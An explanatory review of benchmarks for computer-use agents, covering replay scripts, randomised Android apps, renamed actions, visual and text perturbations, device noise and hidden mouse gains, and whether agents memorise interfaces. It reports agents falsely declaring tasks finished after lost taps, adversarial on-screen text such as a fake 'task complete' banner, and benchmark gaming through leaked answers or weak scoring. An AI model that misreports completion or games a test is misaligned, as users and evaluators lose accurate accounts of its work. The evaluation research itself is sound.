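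Recordings sometimes stop working because real software is only roughly deterministic. About 10% of OSWorld tasks use live websites, which change their layouts and block automated visitors. Programs also take varying amounts of time to load, so a click can come before the button has appeared. *PreAct* (2026) stores successful runs as small programs for later use. Its program for an OSWorld task involving Chrome's browsing history reached the required state in three of five repeats, because the browser's starting state varied slightly. If every recording had a 90% chance of working again, the 92% in the example above would fall to 83%.

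The proof also bears on how developers should report results. Researchers introduced pass@*k* for code generation, where a tester can run several candidate programs and keep one that works, and the failed ones do no harm. But a failed attempt on a computer may already have sent an email to the wrong person. D'Oro and colleagues argue that success on a single attempt is what matters to a user. Systems that choose among several attempts raise a similar concern, although they choose without seeing the official score. In Yutori's table, Agent S3 with GPT-5 scores 62.6% from one attempt and 69.9% when it chooses from ten. That gain depends on a virtual machine that testers can reset, which most people's computers don't have.

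### Changing the test between attempts

DigiWorld is designed to make recordings useless. D'Oro and colleagues built its 15 Android apps, which cover activities such as banking, email, shopping and ordering food. A typical scenario is "Send \$<amount> to <recipient>", and the test software fills in the blanks. It then chooses one of about ten sets of data for the app, one of about ten visual themes and one of about ten starting screens. Across 387 scenarios, these variations give more than 3.2 million combinations. A recording that taps the third name in the contact list will probably pay the wrong person once the list changes. If the app opens on the settings page, the script may never reach the contacts.

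Random combinations can easily produce tasks that are impossible, such as sending \$200 from a wallet that holds \$50, or already complete, such as making a payment that is already there. DigiWorld's software therefore checks in advance that each combination is possible and consistent, and it runs the scoring check on the starting state to discard tasks that are already complete. Checking tasks in this way is one of five design principles that D'Oro and colleagues propose for computer-use benchmarks. The other four are scoring that reads the app's internal records instead of asking another AI model to judge screenshots, realistic apps, an environment with no outside connections that testers can reset exactly, and independent variation of several features at once. They cite audits in which researchers obtained near-perfect scores on major benchmarks without solving any tasks, which shows that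 variation is not enough if the scoring is weak.

By the paper's own assessment, none of ten earlier benchmarks meets all five standards. OSWorld does well on realism and scoring but fails completely on variation, because each task has only one starting state and one goal.

On DigiWorld the script's score fell to 6.9%. It succeeded only at simple navigation, such as logging out or showing the contact list, where the button stays in the same place even when other things change. It failed almost every task that involved searching or filtering data. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7%, Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same, and GPT-5.4 scored clearly lower.

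### Which changes affect the model

The variation also makes it possible to measure how sensitive a model is to each kind of change. D'Oro and colleagues compared pairs of configurations that differed in only one respect, such as the same payment with the same data and starting screen in light and dark colours. They took the difference in success rate, ignored its sign and averaged over all the pairs. These are the averages for Claude Opus 4.6:

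| What changes | Example | Average change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | Send \$50 or \$200 | 18.6 points |
| Data in the app | 3 contacts or 50 | 17.1 points |
| Visual theme | Light or dark colours | 16.1 points |
| Starting screen | Home page or settings | 14.4 points |

These averages measure how unstable the results are, and they don't show that unfamiliar versions are harder. If dark colours lower the success rate by 16 points in one scenario and raise it by 16 in another, the average absolute change is 16 points, but the net change is zero.

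Some of the instability is also luck between runs. In an appendix, D'Oro and colleagues tried to remove this effect from data with three attempts per configuration. They estimated that the true success rates within a scenario had a standard deviation of only about 5 points between configurations, and that luck explained most of the observed spread. The table therefore does not establish that new data disturb Claude Opus 4.6 more than new colours do. The differences between apps are much larger. A change of theme moved the model's success rate by an average of 5 points in one of the shopping apps and 31 points in the video app.

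The same problem affects any overall score from a varied test, because the scenarios and configurations are samples. D'Oro and colleagues simulated a benchmark like DigiWorld to find out how often a nominal 95% margin of error would contain the true score. A margin that accounted only for random variation between repeated attempts contained it 17% of the time. Also accounting for the choice of configurations raised this to 56%, and adding the choice of scenarios raised it to 95%.

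### Recall by the script and recall by the model

The replay result proves that an agent can pass a fixed test by recall, but not that Claude Opus 4.6 passed OSWorld that way. The script had recordings only because the model had already solved the tasks, and it would have scored the same whether the model had worked out what to click or recalled the steps from training. The experiment shows that fixed benchmarks can't rule out recall, but D'Oro and colleagues go too far when they say it confirms that such benchmarks largely measure whether an agent has the right sequence.

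The suspicion is reasonable because the answers are available online. Xie and colleagues publish the trajectories from all verified runs for other researchers to study, and a developer could train on them deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI rates the risk that OSWorld's answers have leaked into training data as medium. It adds that an agent could in principle find the benchmark online and download the finished file, but it knows of no case of this happening.

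DigiWorld provides some evidence about the model itself. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.8 points more than a script made from its own successes, so in at least that share of attempts it must have used what was on the screen to decide where to tap, which a fixed sequence of actions could not do. It had no programming tools or other way around the interface, so a workaround can't explain its score, as one always might on OSWorld. The team built the apps for this benchmark, so the model is unlikely to have practised on them.

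The gap between the model's 70.6% on OSWorld and its 45.7% on DigiWorld doesn't measure how much of its ability came from memory, because the benchmarks have different tasks on different devices, and DigiWorld's tasks may be harder. A fairer comparison would run the same DigiWorld scenarios with the sources of variation switched off and then on, to see how far the model's score falls. The published replay comparison doesn't include a run with variation switched off.

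Phones are also simpler to operate than desktops. A phone app usually fills the screen, and the agent in DigiWorld only taps, scrolls, types and presses the home and back buttons. It never has to manage overlapping windows, drag an object precisely or use a keyboard shortcut. D'Oro and colleagues acknowledge that extending their approach to desktop software would take a lot of engineering.

The larger limitation is how familiar the apps are. D'Oro and colleagues designed them to behave like real products, with names such as Eats and Ryde, and they give their own benchmark full marks for realism. They give OpenApps, an earlier benchmark, only partial marks because its apps are purpose-built and not copies of real products, although DigiWorld's apps are purpose-built too. The resemblance to real products makes the results more relevant to everyday use, but it also makes them weaker evidence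 of general ability, because a model can apply what it has learned from thousands of similar apps. DigiWorld's themes change the colours, fonts and spacing but keep the usual names for commands, so a model that has learned to look for the word "Send" can still find it.

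## The same task with renamed actions, new appearance or interruptions

DigiWorld kept the usual names for commands, so an agent could still look for the word "Send". Gu and colleagues did the reverse, renaming the commands and leaving everything else unchanged. Other teams have changed colours, fonts and text, or added pop-ups and clicks that don't register. Researchers call these changes perturbations. They alter the interface but not the task or, in principle, its solution.

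A lower score can again mean that the agent was reusing patterns, had trouble seeing or clicking the new controls, or faced a harder task. The studies below mainly compare agents with other models or with their own undisturbed runs, rather than with a human baseline.

### Renaming the actions

Gu and colleagues' method, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), is a layer of software between the agent and the test environment. The agent normally receives a list of actions, each with a name, a description and a format. PIPE replaces the names in everything the agent reads. When the agent uses a new name, PIPE translates it back to the original before passing it on, so the environment runs as before. An agent that uses an old name gets an error message.

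The milder renaming replaces each name with a synonym, so "search" might become "find" and "click" might become "press". Several reviewers checked that the synonyms kept the meaning. The stronger renaming uses meaningless symbols such as "z1" and "z2", so the agent has to rely on the descriptions.

The team applied both to 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym, including household chores described in words, databases, an online shop and word games. All are text interfaces, and most of the models are small or old, so the results are better evidence of how a certain kind of training affects a model than of how well today's desktop agents work.

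The most striking result comes from WebShop, a simulated shop where the score measures how well the purchase matches the request. The AgentLM models in the table are versions of LLaMA 2, an open model from 2023, trained to imitate recorded trajectories from AgentBench.

| Model | Trained on AgentBench trajectories | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-13B | Yes | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
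| AgentLM-70B | Yes | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not known | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not known | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Not known | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

GPT-3.5 scored higher with the new names than with the old ones, so renaming can't have made the shop much harder in general. The natural explanation for the collapse in the AgentLM models' scores is that those models were reusing patterns.

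Gu and colleagues group GPT-5-mini with the models that had no trajectory training, but it also proved fragile on some tasks. It handled synonyms in the shop but not symbols, and in AgentGym's version of the same shop its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either. On the AgentBench database tasks, its score stayed between 58 and 59 throughout, even with meaningless names. OpenAI doesn't publish what it trains on, so GPT-5-mini may have learned habits from similar shops, or it may have failed for some unrelated reason.

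The team also trained several open models on AgentGym trajectories and tested each one before and after. This comparison is cleaner because it includes the untrained baseline that the table above lacks. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B in three environments with 200 tasks each. ALFWorld consists of household chores, and SciWorld of simple science experiments.

| Environment | Names | Before training | After training | Gain |
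|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Original | 10.8 | 86.4 | +75.7 |
| | Synonyms | 13.3 | 80.4 | +67.1 |
| | Symbols | 14.6 | 84.7 | +70.1 |
| SciWorld | Original | 60.1 | 86.2 | +26.1 |
| | Synonyms | 55.3 | 67.1 | +11.8 |
| | Symbols | 50.8 | 59.5 | +8.7 |
| ALFWorld | Original | 46.0 | 51.0 | +5.0 |
| | Synonyms | 47.0 | 36.5 | −10.5 |
| | Symbols | 52.0 | 37.5 | −14.5 |

The effect of renaming actions varies by task, even for the same model trained in the same way. In the shop, the model keeps nearly all of its gain from training. In the science experiments, it keeps less than half. In the household chores, training helps a little with the old names but makes the model worse with the new ones. Chance could shift the household comparison by about 7 points, but the training gain differs by 15 to 20 points between the old and new names.

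Qwen3-8B had little trouble in the shop environment where the AgentLM models failed, so imitating trajectories doesn't inevitably make a model depend on action names. Gu and colleagues suggest that the number of actions matters. The shop has two action names to learn, the household environment has 13 and the science environment has 26. They argue that a model can learn what each action does when it gets many examples of a few actions, but relies on the wording when it has to learn many at once. This fits the results in the table, but the environments differ in many other ways, and the team didn't vary the number of actions within one environment.

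### What agents do after an error message

The trajectories are more revealing than the scores. In one attempt at the shop, a trained agent tried to `click` on an option and received a message that the action was invalid and that it should use `press` instead. It then tried to `click` on another option and got the same message. In a household task, another trained agent tried `go to`, was told to use `navigate to`, and tried `go to` again.

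The agent repeated an action after it had failed, as one would expect if it were reusing patterns. Misreading the screen cannot explain this, because the agent had no screen. Nor can the difficulty of the task, because the error message contained the right word, which made the mistake easy to fix.

After training, both models often used old action names when SciWorld's actions were renamed. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, did so 13 to 14 times per task on average. Qwen3-8B did so about 4 times when the new names were synonyms and 7 times when they were symbols. Before training, neither model averaged more than 0.15 times per task.

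Gu and colleagues write that untrained models virtually never make this mistake, but their full results contain an exception. In the database query environment, PIPE changed only the label that opens a code block, from "sql", which is common in code online, to "query" or "z". When the label was "z", the untrained GPT-4o-mini still used "sql" about once per task, and Qwen3-8B did so nearly as often. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell only from 14% to 13.5%, presumably because it switched to the new label after the error. Qwen3-8B's fell from 14.5% to 2.5%. Ordinary pretraining evidently teaches models interface patterns too, and models differ in whether they can drop them.

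### Measuring a preference for old names

A drop in the score shows what an agent loses when the old names are gone. Gu and colleagues also wanted to know which names an agent prefers when it has a choice. They listed each action under its original name and a synonym, told the agent that both worked, and counted. Interface Reliance (IR) is

IR = exp[ (1 ÷ *K*) × Σ log( (*o*ₖ + *α*) ÷ (*s*ₖ + *α*) ) ]

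Here *K* is the number of tasks, *o*ₖ is how often the agent used original names in task *k*, and *s*ₖ is how often it used synonyms. The constant *α*, normally 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 3 means the agent used original names about three times as often as synonyms in a typical task, and an IR of 1 means it had no overall preference. The team ran everything twice, listing the original name first in one run and second in the other, because a model may favour whichever name comes first.

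The logarithm turns the result into a geometric mean, which keeps one long task from dominating. In some tasks, for example, GPT-3.5 used the synonym once and never used the original, which gives a ratio of (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. In others it used the original 20 times and never used the synonym, which gives 21. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 21 is 10.75, almost all of it from the second task, while the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 21), or about 3.2.

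Training raised the IR of Qwen3-8B in SciWorld from 0.53 to 2.65 and that of Gemma 3 4B from 0.88 to 7.69. Both models had slightly favoured the synonyms before training, so the preference for the old names came from training. The highest IR was 15.5, for the smaller AgentLM model on AgentBench's household tasks. The renaming there changed only the labels in front of the agent's thoughts and actions, such as "ACTION" to "MOVE", so this value reflects a preference for a familiar format more than for familiar tool names.

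An IR near 1 also doesn't show that an agent can manage without the original interface. In AgentBench's WebShop, where the AgentLM models' performance collapsed, their IR is 1.00 and 0.93, which would suggest little or no preference for the old names. An agent that always follows the first name on the list would also produce a value of 1, since the two orders cancel out. So would an agent that makes no valid calls under either name, because (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) is 1. Or the models may have been able to use the new names only when the old ones were listed beside them.

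A model's dependence on the original action names can also grow and then shrink during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the data and tested it after each. On database tasks, the score with original names rose early while the scores with new names fell. The gap later narrowed, but in SciWorld it never closed. A developer who tracked only the score with original names could easily stop training when the model was most dependent on them.

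### Colours, fonts and text

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents handle changes to what is on the screen. Its researchers built six simple browser apps: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, maps, a shop and a code editor. A settings file controls each app's appearance and content. They compared a default version with seven others, using 15 short tasks such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list. A task counts as solved only if the complete state of the apps is right at the end, so an agent that adds the milk but also deletes something else fails. The researchers ran seven agents more than 10,000 times in total.

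These are the average success rates for four of the models, in per cent:

| Version | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 75 | 78 | 41 | 21 |
| Black and white | 77 | 82 | 42 | 29 |
| Dark theme | 69 | 81 | 5 | 12 |
| Ornate handwriting font | 76 | 84 | 43 | 23 |
| German text | 82 | 79 | 42 | 2 |
| Long descriptions | 78 | 82 | 19 | 12 |
| Misleading descriptions | 75 | 79 | 23 | 7 |
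| Adversarial text | 75 | 81 | 23 | 2 |

Ullrich and colleagues emphasise that Kimi-VL's success rate ranges from 63% to 4%, but this excludes tasks the model never solved in any version. Over all 15 tasks, the range is 29% to 2%, which is still a very large relative difference.

The changes barely affect the scores of the two strongest models. GPT-4o's average is lowest in the default version, and Claude 4 Sonnet's averages stay between 69% and 82%. This is weaker evidence against pattern reuse than it looks, because the harness gave both models the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot. A new colour or font doesn't change the tree, so an agent that reads the tree can ignore half of the perturbations. In a smaller test, GPT-4o solved every task with the tree and 11% of tasks without it. The German version is a better test because it also changes the text in the tree, and both models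 handled it. However, their training data presumably includes a great deal of German, so the change is not a rare one.

UI-TARS, an open model trained specifically to operate interfaces, works only from screenshots. Its score fell from 41% to 5% under the dark theme, which could be a sign that it depends on familiar light-coloured screens. A further experiment points to a problem with perception. At a resolution of 1920 × 1080, UI-TARS scored 69% with the default theme and 6% with the dark one. At 1280 × 720, it scored 63% and 61%. The apps, commands and colours were the same at both resolutions, so UI-TARS could do the tasks in dark colours and must have failed to detect or locate something in the larger image. Low contrast in the dark theme, which Ullrich and colleagues suggest as the reason, can't be the only cause, since the smaller image has the same colours. Perhaps the training data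 included few large dark screens, in which case the poor perception comes from unfamiliarity with such screens.

The results of changing the text are harder to interpret. UI-TARS lost about half of its successes when the apps contained long, misleading or adversarial text, and the share of runs in which it opened an irrelevant app rose from 5% to between 31% and 37%. The adversarial text included, for example, a banner stating that the task was complete. Extra text gives people more to read and get wrong too, and no people took the test for comparison. Kimi-VL's failure in German may show that it relies on English labels, or only that its German is poor. A person who knew the apps by heart but didn't know German might do no better.

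The perturbations sometimes helped. Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, opened the page the user asked for in 6% of attempts in the default version and in 100% when the descriptions were misleading, an improvement that no theory of memorised interfaces predicts.

All eight versions change colours, fonts and text but don't deliberately rearrange the controls. UI-TARS did equally well in English and German, which could mean that it understands both languages or that it relies little on the words because the buttons are in familiar places. A version with the same words in different places would help show which explanation is right.

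### How much changes when nothing changes

Even in the default version of OpenApps, Claude 4 Sonnet managed to create an empty file in only 60% of its attempts and to delete files in 50%. To separate this ordinary inconsistency from the effect of the changes, Ullrich and colleagues compare two standard deviations of success, one within a single version of the apps and one across all versions. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the standard deviation of a single attempt is

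√( *p*(1 − *p*) )

UI-TARS, for example, succeeded 93% of the time at removing a saved place from the map in the default version of the task, so the standard deviation is about 0.25. It always succeeded in the black-and-white, ornate-font and German versions. It always failed with the dark theme, long descriptions and adversarial text, and it succeeded 20% of the time with misleading descriptions. Its average over the eight versions is about 52%, with a standard deviation of 0.50. A tester who ran only the default version, even a thousand times, would conclude that the agent is nearly perfect at this task and would miss the three versions in which it always fails.

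For UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the standard deviation across versions was often more than twice that within a version. The differences were smaller for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and some of their extreme figures may be due to chance. For example, GPT-4o's success rate at forwarding a message ranges from 0% to 43% between versions. A rate of 42.86% fits three successes in seven runs, and the default version's rate of 7.14% fits one in fourteen. The researchers also singled this task out because it varied the most, and the most variable of 15 tasks will show a large spread even if every version is equally hard. Chance also explained much of the spread in DigiWorld.

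### Interruptions and lost clicks

Real devices also disrupt tasks in ways that a static benchmark leaves out. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) takes the 116 tasks of an existing Android benchmark and adds a layer of software between the agent and the phone that can introduce 24 kinds of disturbance. Some change the screen, for instance by enlarging the text or rotating the display. Others insert something unexpected, such as an advertisement, a permission request or a rating prompt. The rest interfere with the agent's actions, so that a tap arrives late or gets lost. The team ran each task undisturbed and then with one fixed disturbance.

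The eight models are open models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues report that every agent lost between 13 and 36 points, but both ends of that range need correcting. The undisturbed scores for the two UI-TARS models come from their developers' paper, so the comparison mixes two laboratories' set-ups. One of these models had the 36-point loss. The other lost between 3 and 13 points depending on the kind of disturbance, so the reported minimum is too high. The remaining six models, all from the GUI-Owl family, lost between 13.4 and 24.6 points. The strongest of them fell from 67.7% to 43.1%. With 116 tasks, chance can easily change the difference between two scores by 6 or 7 points, but it wouldn't lower all six models' scores this much.

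Liu and colleagues conclude that changes to the screen do the most consistent damage and lost or delayed taps do the least. Each task received only one disturbance, so differences between the tasks may also affect this comparison. One of the smaller models lost only 2 points to interruptions, but without disturbances it had solved just 32% of the tasks used to test them, compared with 55% of those used to test screen changes.

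The study's best evidence of pattern reuse is how agents behaved after the screen changed. When the display rotated or the text grew, agents often tapped where the button would have been in the usual layout. When the screen didn't react, they tapped the same place again, in extreme cases dozens of times. The researchers infer that the agents had learned to associate functions with regions of the screen. However, a model that is bad at turning a rotated picture into coordinates would also miss, and the researchers didn't report asking the agents to tap named buttons on the altered screens before starting the tasks. The repeated taps are less ambiguous than the first miss, because an agent that chooses actions for their effects should try something else after the second or third tap has done nothing.

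The same tendency to retry helps when a tap is lost, because tapping again is then the right response. Liu and colleagues point out that the small performance losses in this group are largely a side effect of this tendency, so they don't show that the agents detected the failure. In other attempts, agents continued with their plan as if a lost tap had worked, and declared the task finished even though the screen had never changed.

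Agents can fail interrupted tasks for several reasons. Some mistook a pop-up for part of the task and worked through its dialogue boxes until they ran out of steps. They failed to keep to the task, which has little to do with recalling an old layout. Closing a pop-up also takes extra steps, so the task becomes somewhat harder for anyone, even an agent that handles the pop-up perfectly. A person would lose a second or two, but the study includes no human times or success rates for comparison.

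The team then tried a remedy that required no training. Before each action, GUI-Owl-7B had to check four things: whether it was repeating a failed attempt, whether its last action had worked, whether something unrelated covered the screen, and whether it was still on the right task. If it found a problem, it had a few steps to fix it. The number of failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The model could evidently detect some of its mistakes when prompted to check for them, so missing knowledge wasn't the whole problem. But the checks left its sensitivity to disturbances almost unchanged, since disturbances caused 16 additional failures before the remedy and 15 after it.

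### Newer models under noise

The results so far mostly concern models well behind the current ones. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in seven agent systems, five that operate websites from a desktop and two that operate phones. The benchmark has 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with 42 kinds of noise. Visual noise covers or distorts what the agent sees, temporal noise delays it, behavioural noise changes how controls respond, and logical noise adds ambiguous or contradictory text. The web tasks run on saved copies of websites, which the researchers altered automatically and then checked by hand to make sure each task still worked.

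All seven systems did worse with noise, losing between 13.8% and 78.6% of their clean pass@3 score. These are relative losses, so they can't be compared directly with the point drops in *AndroidReality*. A 50% relative loss could be a fall from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%.

Pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, also understates the drop in performance. Suppose noise lowers an agent's chance of solving a task in a single attempt from 70% to 50%, a relative loss of 29%. Its pass@3 falls from 97.3% (1 − 0.3³) to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³), a relative loss of only 10%.

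Noise therefore hurts stronger models too, but the losses are weak evidence about whether they memorised interfaces. Each attempt ends after ten steps, and closing two pop-ups uses two of them, so even an agent that understands the website perfectly could run out. The benchmark compares agents with their own clean runs, so it doesn't measure how much harder the noise would make the tasks for people under the same limit. The harness, meaning the software around the model, may also matter a great deal. Six of the seven systems use the same configuration of GPT-5.5, so any differences among those six come from the harness, the tasks or the platform, not from what the model learned in training.

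Wu and colleagues also list AgentHijack, a 2026 benchmark that adds nine kinds of common disturbance to desktop tasks in a virtual machine. Its setting is closer to OSWorld's than that of *RealGUINoise*, which takes its tasks from websites and phones.

*RealGUINoise* also measures how much an agent's actions differ between clean and noisy runs, which is more direct evidence on whether agents replay stored sequences. The measure is the number of actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one run into the other, relative to the length of the run. When an agent succeeded both times, the average was still 0.81, or roughly eight edits for a run of ten actions. A script that replays clicks would score 0. The agents reached the same goal by a substantially different route, which is evidence against the crudest form of pattern reuse, replaying a fixed sequence of actions. They could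 still be reusing subtler patterns, such as always looking for a button labelled "Search". Some of the difference must also be ordinary variation, because an agent rarely takes exactly the same route twice even on an unchanged website. Isolating the effect of the noise requires comparing 0.81 with the figure for two clean runs of the same task.

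## Interfaces whose control rule must be discovered

In most of the tests so far, the mouse worked as usual. Renaming a command or darkening the screen doesn't change how far the pointer travels, and a lost tap works on the second try. Lu and colleagues changed the control rule itself. In LatentGUIWorld, an agent may have to find out how the interface responds to its movements before it can do a simple task such as dragging a shape into an outline. This comes close to a test of agency, if an agent is defined as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

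### Three levels of evidence

Lu and colleagues classify tasks by the least evidence an agent would need to succeed reliably if it knew everything except the setting for the current attempt.

- At level I₀, background knowledge and the visible screen are enough. A job that runs through four programs and a hundred steps still belongs here if every control behaves as expected.
- At level I₁, the agent has to try something, and the result displays the answer. If an unlabelled icon shows its name when the pointer is over it, the agent only has to hover and read.
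- At level I₂, the agent has to compare its action with the effect. A screenshot may show that an object has moved 50 pixels, but this could mean half speed after a 100-pixel mouse movement or double speed after a 25-pixel one.

### The matched tasks

The benchmark has three pairs of tasks, with 150 test attempts at each of the six versions. Both versions in a pair have the same goal and instruction.

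In *Drag*, the agent moves a solid shape into the matching one of five to eight outlines. In the ordinary version, which Lu and colleagues call exocentric (fixed view), the pointer moves over a fixed scene, so the task is I₀. In the egocentric (moving view) version, the pointer stays in the middle of the screen and the scene slides beneath it, much as the view turns in a first-person game. The gain, which is the distance the object moves per pixel of mouse movement, varies between attempts and isn't shown on the screen, so the task is I₂.

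*Ten-Choice* shows ten identical icons, each with a message that appears only when the pointer is over it. The agent has to click the icon with a particular message. With a fixed view, the task is I₁, because hovering reveals the answer. With a moving view, the agent also has to cope with an unknown gain to reach the icons, so the task becomes I₂.

*Rotation* resembles the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The agent turns part of a picture until it lines up with the rest, either by moving the mouse sideways (the inner-ring version) or by dragging around a surrounding ring (the outer-ring version). Both versions are I₂, since the agent doesn't know the gain or the direction of turning in advance. Only the first release of the mouse button counts.

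### One drag, worked through

Suppose a shape is 350 pixels from its outline. The agent picks it up and moves the mouse 100 pixels towards the outline, but the shape travels only 50. The gain is therefore

*g* = 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5

Moving the shape the remaining 300 pixels requires a mouse movement of 300 ÷ 0.5, or 600 pixels. With a gain of 1.5, the same test movement would have moved the shape 150 pixels, and the remaining 200 would require a mouse movement of 133 pixels.

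An agent could also succeed without working out the gain, provided that it kept looking. Suppose it always moves the mouse by the distance that still separates the shape from the outline. After *n* movements,

remaining distance = 350 × |1 − *g*|ⁿ

With a gain of 0.5, the distance shrinks from 350 pixels to 175, then 88, and is about 5 after six movements. The gains in the moving-view tasks all lie between 0.5 and 0.8 or between 1.2 and 1.5, so this crude method at least halves the error with each movement. An agent that watches the screen can therefore still complete the task, though more slowly, and the unknown gain does not fully explain a score near zero.

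### Results

These are the success rates in per cent. The first five models are general-purpose and the other six are specialised in operating interfaces.

| Model | Drag, fixed view | Drag, moving view | Ten-Choice, fixed view | Ten-Choice, moving view | Rotation, inner ring | Rotation, outer ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 32.7 | 16.7 |
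| Kimi-K3 | 100.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 | 3.3 | 25.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0 | 4.7 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 18.0 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.0 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-CUA | 99.3 | 0.7 | 92.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 59.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.0 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32.7 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DART-GUI-7B | 21.3 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
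| EvoCUA-32B | 7.3 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The fixed-view scores are a comprehension check. The top four models can evidently recognise the shapes, read the messages and drag accurately when the mouse behaves normally. Most of the specialised agents can't reliably do even that. Five of the six solve between 8% and 15% of the fixed-view Ten-Choice tasks, where clicking an icon at random would solve 10%.

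On Ten-Choice with a moving view, every model except GPT-6 Astra scores well below 10%. Claude Opus 5 would have scored higher by clicking icons at random, so it must usually have clicked on empty background or run out of responses.

The moving-view versions differ from the ordinary ones in both viewpoint and gain, and Lu and colleagues didn't test a moving view with a gain of 1. In a third of the Drag cases, the outline also starts off-screen. The drop from 100% to 0% therefore can't be attributed to the hidden gain alone.

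The Rotation scores suggest that the moving viewpoint is a large part of the problem. Rotation hides both the gain and the direction, but the scene stays still. Claude Opus 5 solves 32.7% of the inner-ring tasks, while the specialised agents score between 0% and 3.3%. So Opus 5 can sometimes handle an unknown control rule, though it never did in moving-view Drag. Rotation and Drag also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

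### Unequal tools and missing people

Each agent had twelve responses per attempt, but some could do more with a response than others. GPT-6 Astra wrote Python code that could move the mouse and capture screenshots, so one response could contain many actions. Claude Opus 5 could also send several actions at once, but its requests for screenshots counted towards the twelve responses. Kimi-K3 was limited to one action per response, though it received a new screenshot after each action and was instructed to check the screen while holding a drag. GPT-5.6-Sol had separate functions for pressing and releasing the mouse button, which returned a confirmation but no screenshot.

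These differences matter most in tasks that take more steps. If an agent limited to single actions needs two movements to reach each icon in Ten-Choice, it can inspect only five icons before it has to click, and it will miss the right one about half the time. The limit might therefore explain some of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's 56.0% and Kimi-K3's 3.3%, although it can't explain a score as low as 3.3%. In *VeriWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in three-dimensional scenes, changing only the available actions, feedback or inputs moved some success rates from zero to about 80%. Comparing one model's scores on the two versions of a task is therefore safer than comparing different models.

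Lu and colleagues report no human results, so it is unknown how much of the drop people would also show. People can adjust to an unfamiliar gain in other settings. In *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* (Alefantis, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022), seven people steered through a virtual landscape with a joystick whose gain switched at random between normal and double between trials. Alefantis and colleagues concluded that people relied heavily on the visible motion of the scene, not just on an expectation of how the joystick works.

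*Reach adaption to a visuomotor gain with terminal error feedback* (Ikegami, Flanagan and Wolpert, 2022) reports an experiment with 30 volunteers in which the cursor gradually came to travel a third further than the hand. All three groups adapted, including one that never saw the cursor move and learned only whether it had hit the target. But the volunteers had more than 300 reaches to adapt, and the joystick users saw continuous motion, whereas an agent in LatentGUIWorld has still images and twelve responses.

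### Acting before looking, and stopping too late

The trajectories suggest why a model that can see and drag might still fail. In Rotation, agents sometimes sent the press, movement and release together, so the release fixed their score before they had seen how far the picture turned. In moving-view Drag, some agents pressed the button immediately after moving the mouse, without checking where the scene had ended up.

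Bundling is sensible in ordinary software, where a drag nearly always works as expected. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds training tasks for computer-use agents, counts how often a model sent each action on its own. The model sent 91% of its left clicks alone and waited for the result, but it never sent a drag alone. If the models in LatentGUIWorld have picked up the same habit, their failures are partly pattern reuse, because they apply a gesture that works elsewhere to an interface where it doesn't.

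A billiards task in *VeriWorld* also suggests that models do better when they get feedback before committing to an action. Models could see a line showing where their proposed shot was aimed and revise the shot up to three times. The line added no information about the state of the table, but nine of eleven models improved. One rose from 40% to 80%, though each result is based on only a few runs.

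Premature action doesn't explain all the failures. In some attempts at Rotation, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6-Sol each held the button down, looked, adjusted and then released, but their corrections were still unreliable. GPT-6 Astra sometimes lined up the picture correctly and then moved it again before letting go.

That looks like poor control, and the two versions of Rotation support this reading. Both require the same kind of inference, but Claude Opus 5 does half as well when it has to drag around a ring instead of sideways, and the scores of Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6-Sol fall by an even larger proportion. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues similarly found in *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* that advanced models remain unreliable at complex, uncommon mouse operations, and they suspect a shortage of training examples. If they are right, the models fail partly because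 they have had little practice at the movement, whether or not they have understood the rule.

### Two sentences of advice

Lu and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Astra had abilities it wasn't using by adding two sentences to its instructions. One told it to explore the environment before attempting the task. The other was "The current environment is egocentric." They repeated the first 50 test attempts at each moving-view task and changed nothing else.

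| Task | Original instructions | With the two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Drag, moving view | 1 of 50 (2%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Ten-Choice, moving view | 28 of 50 (56%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |

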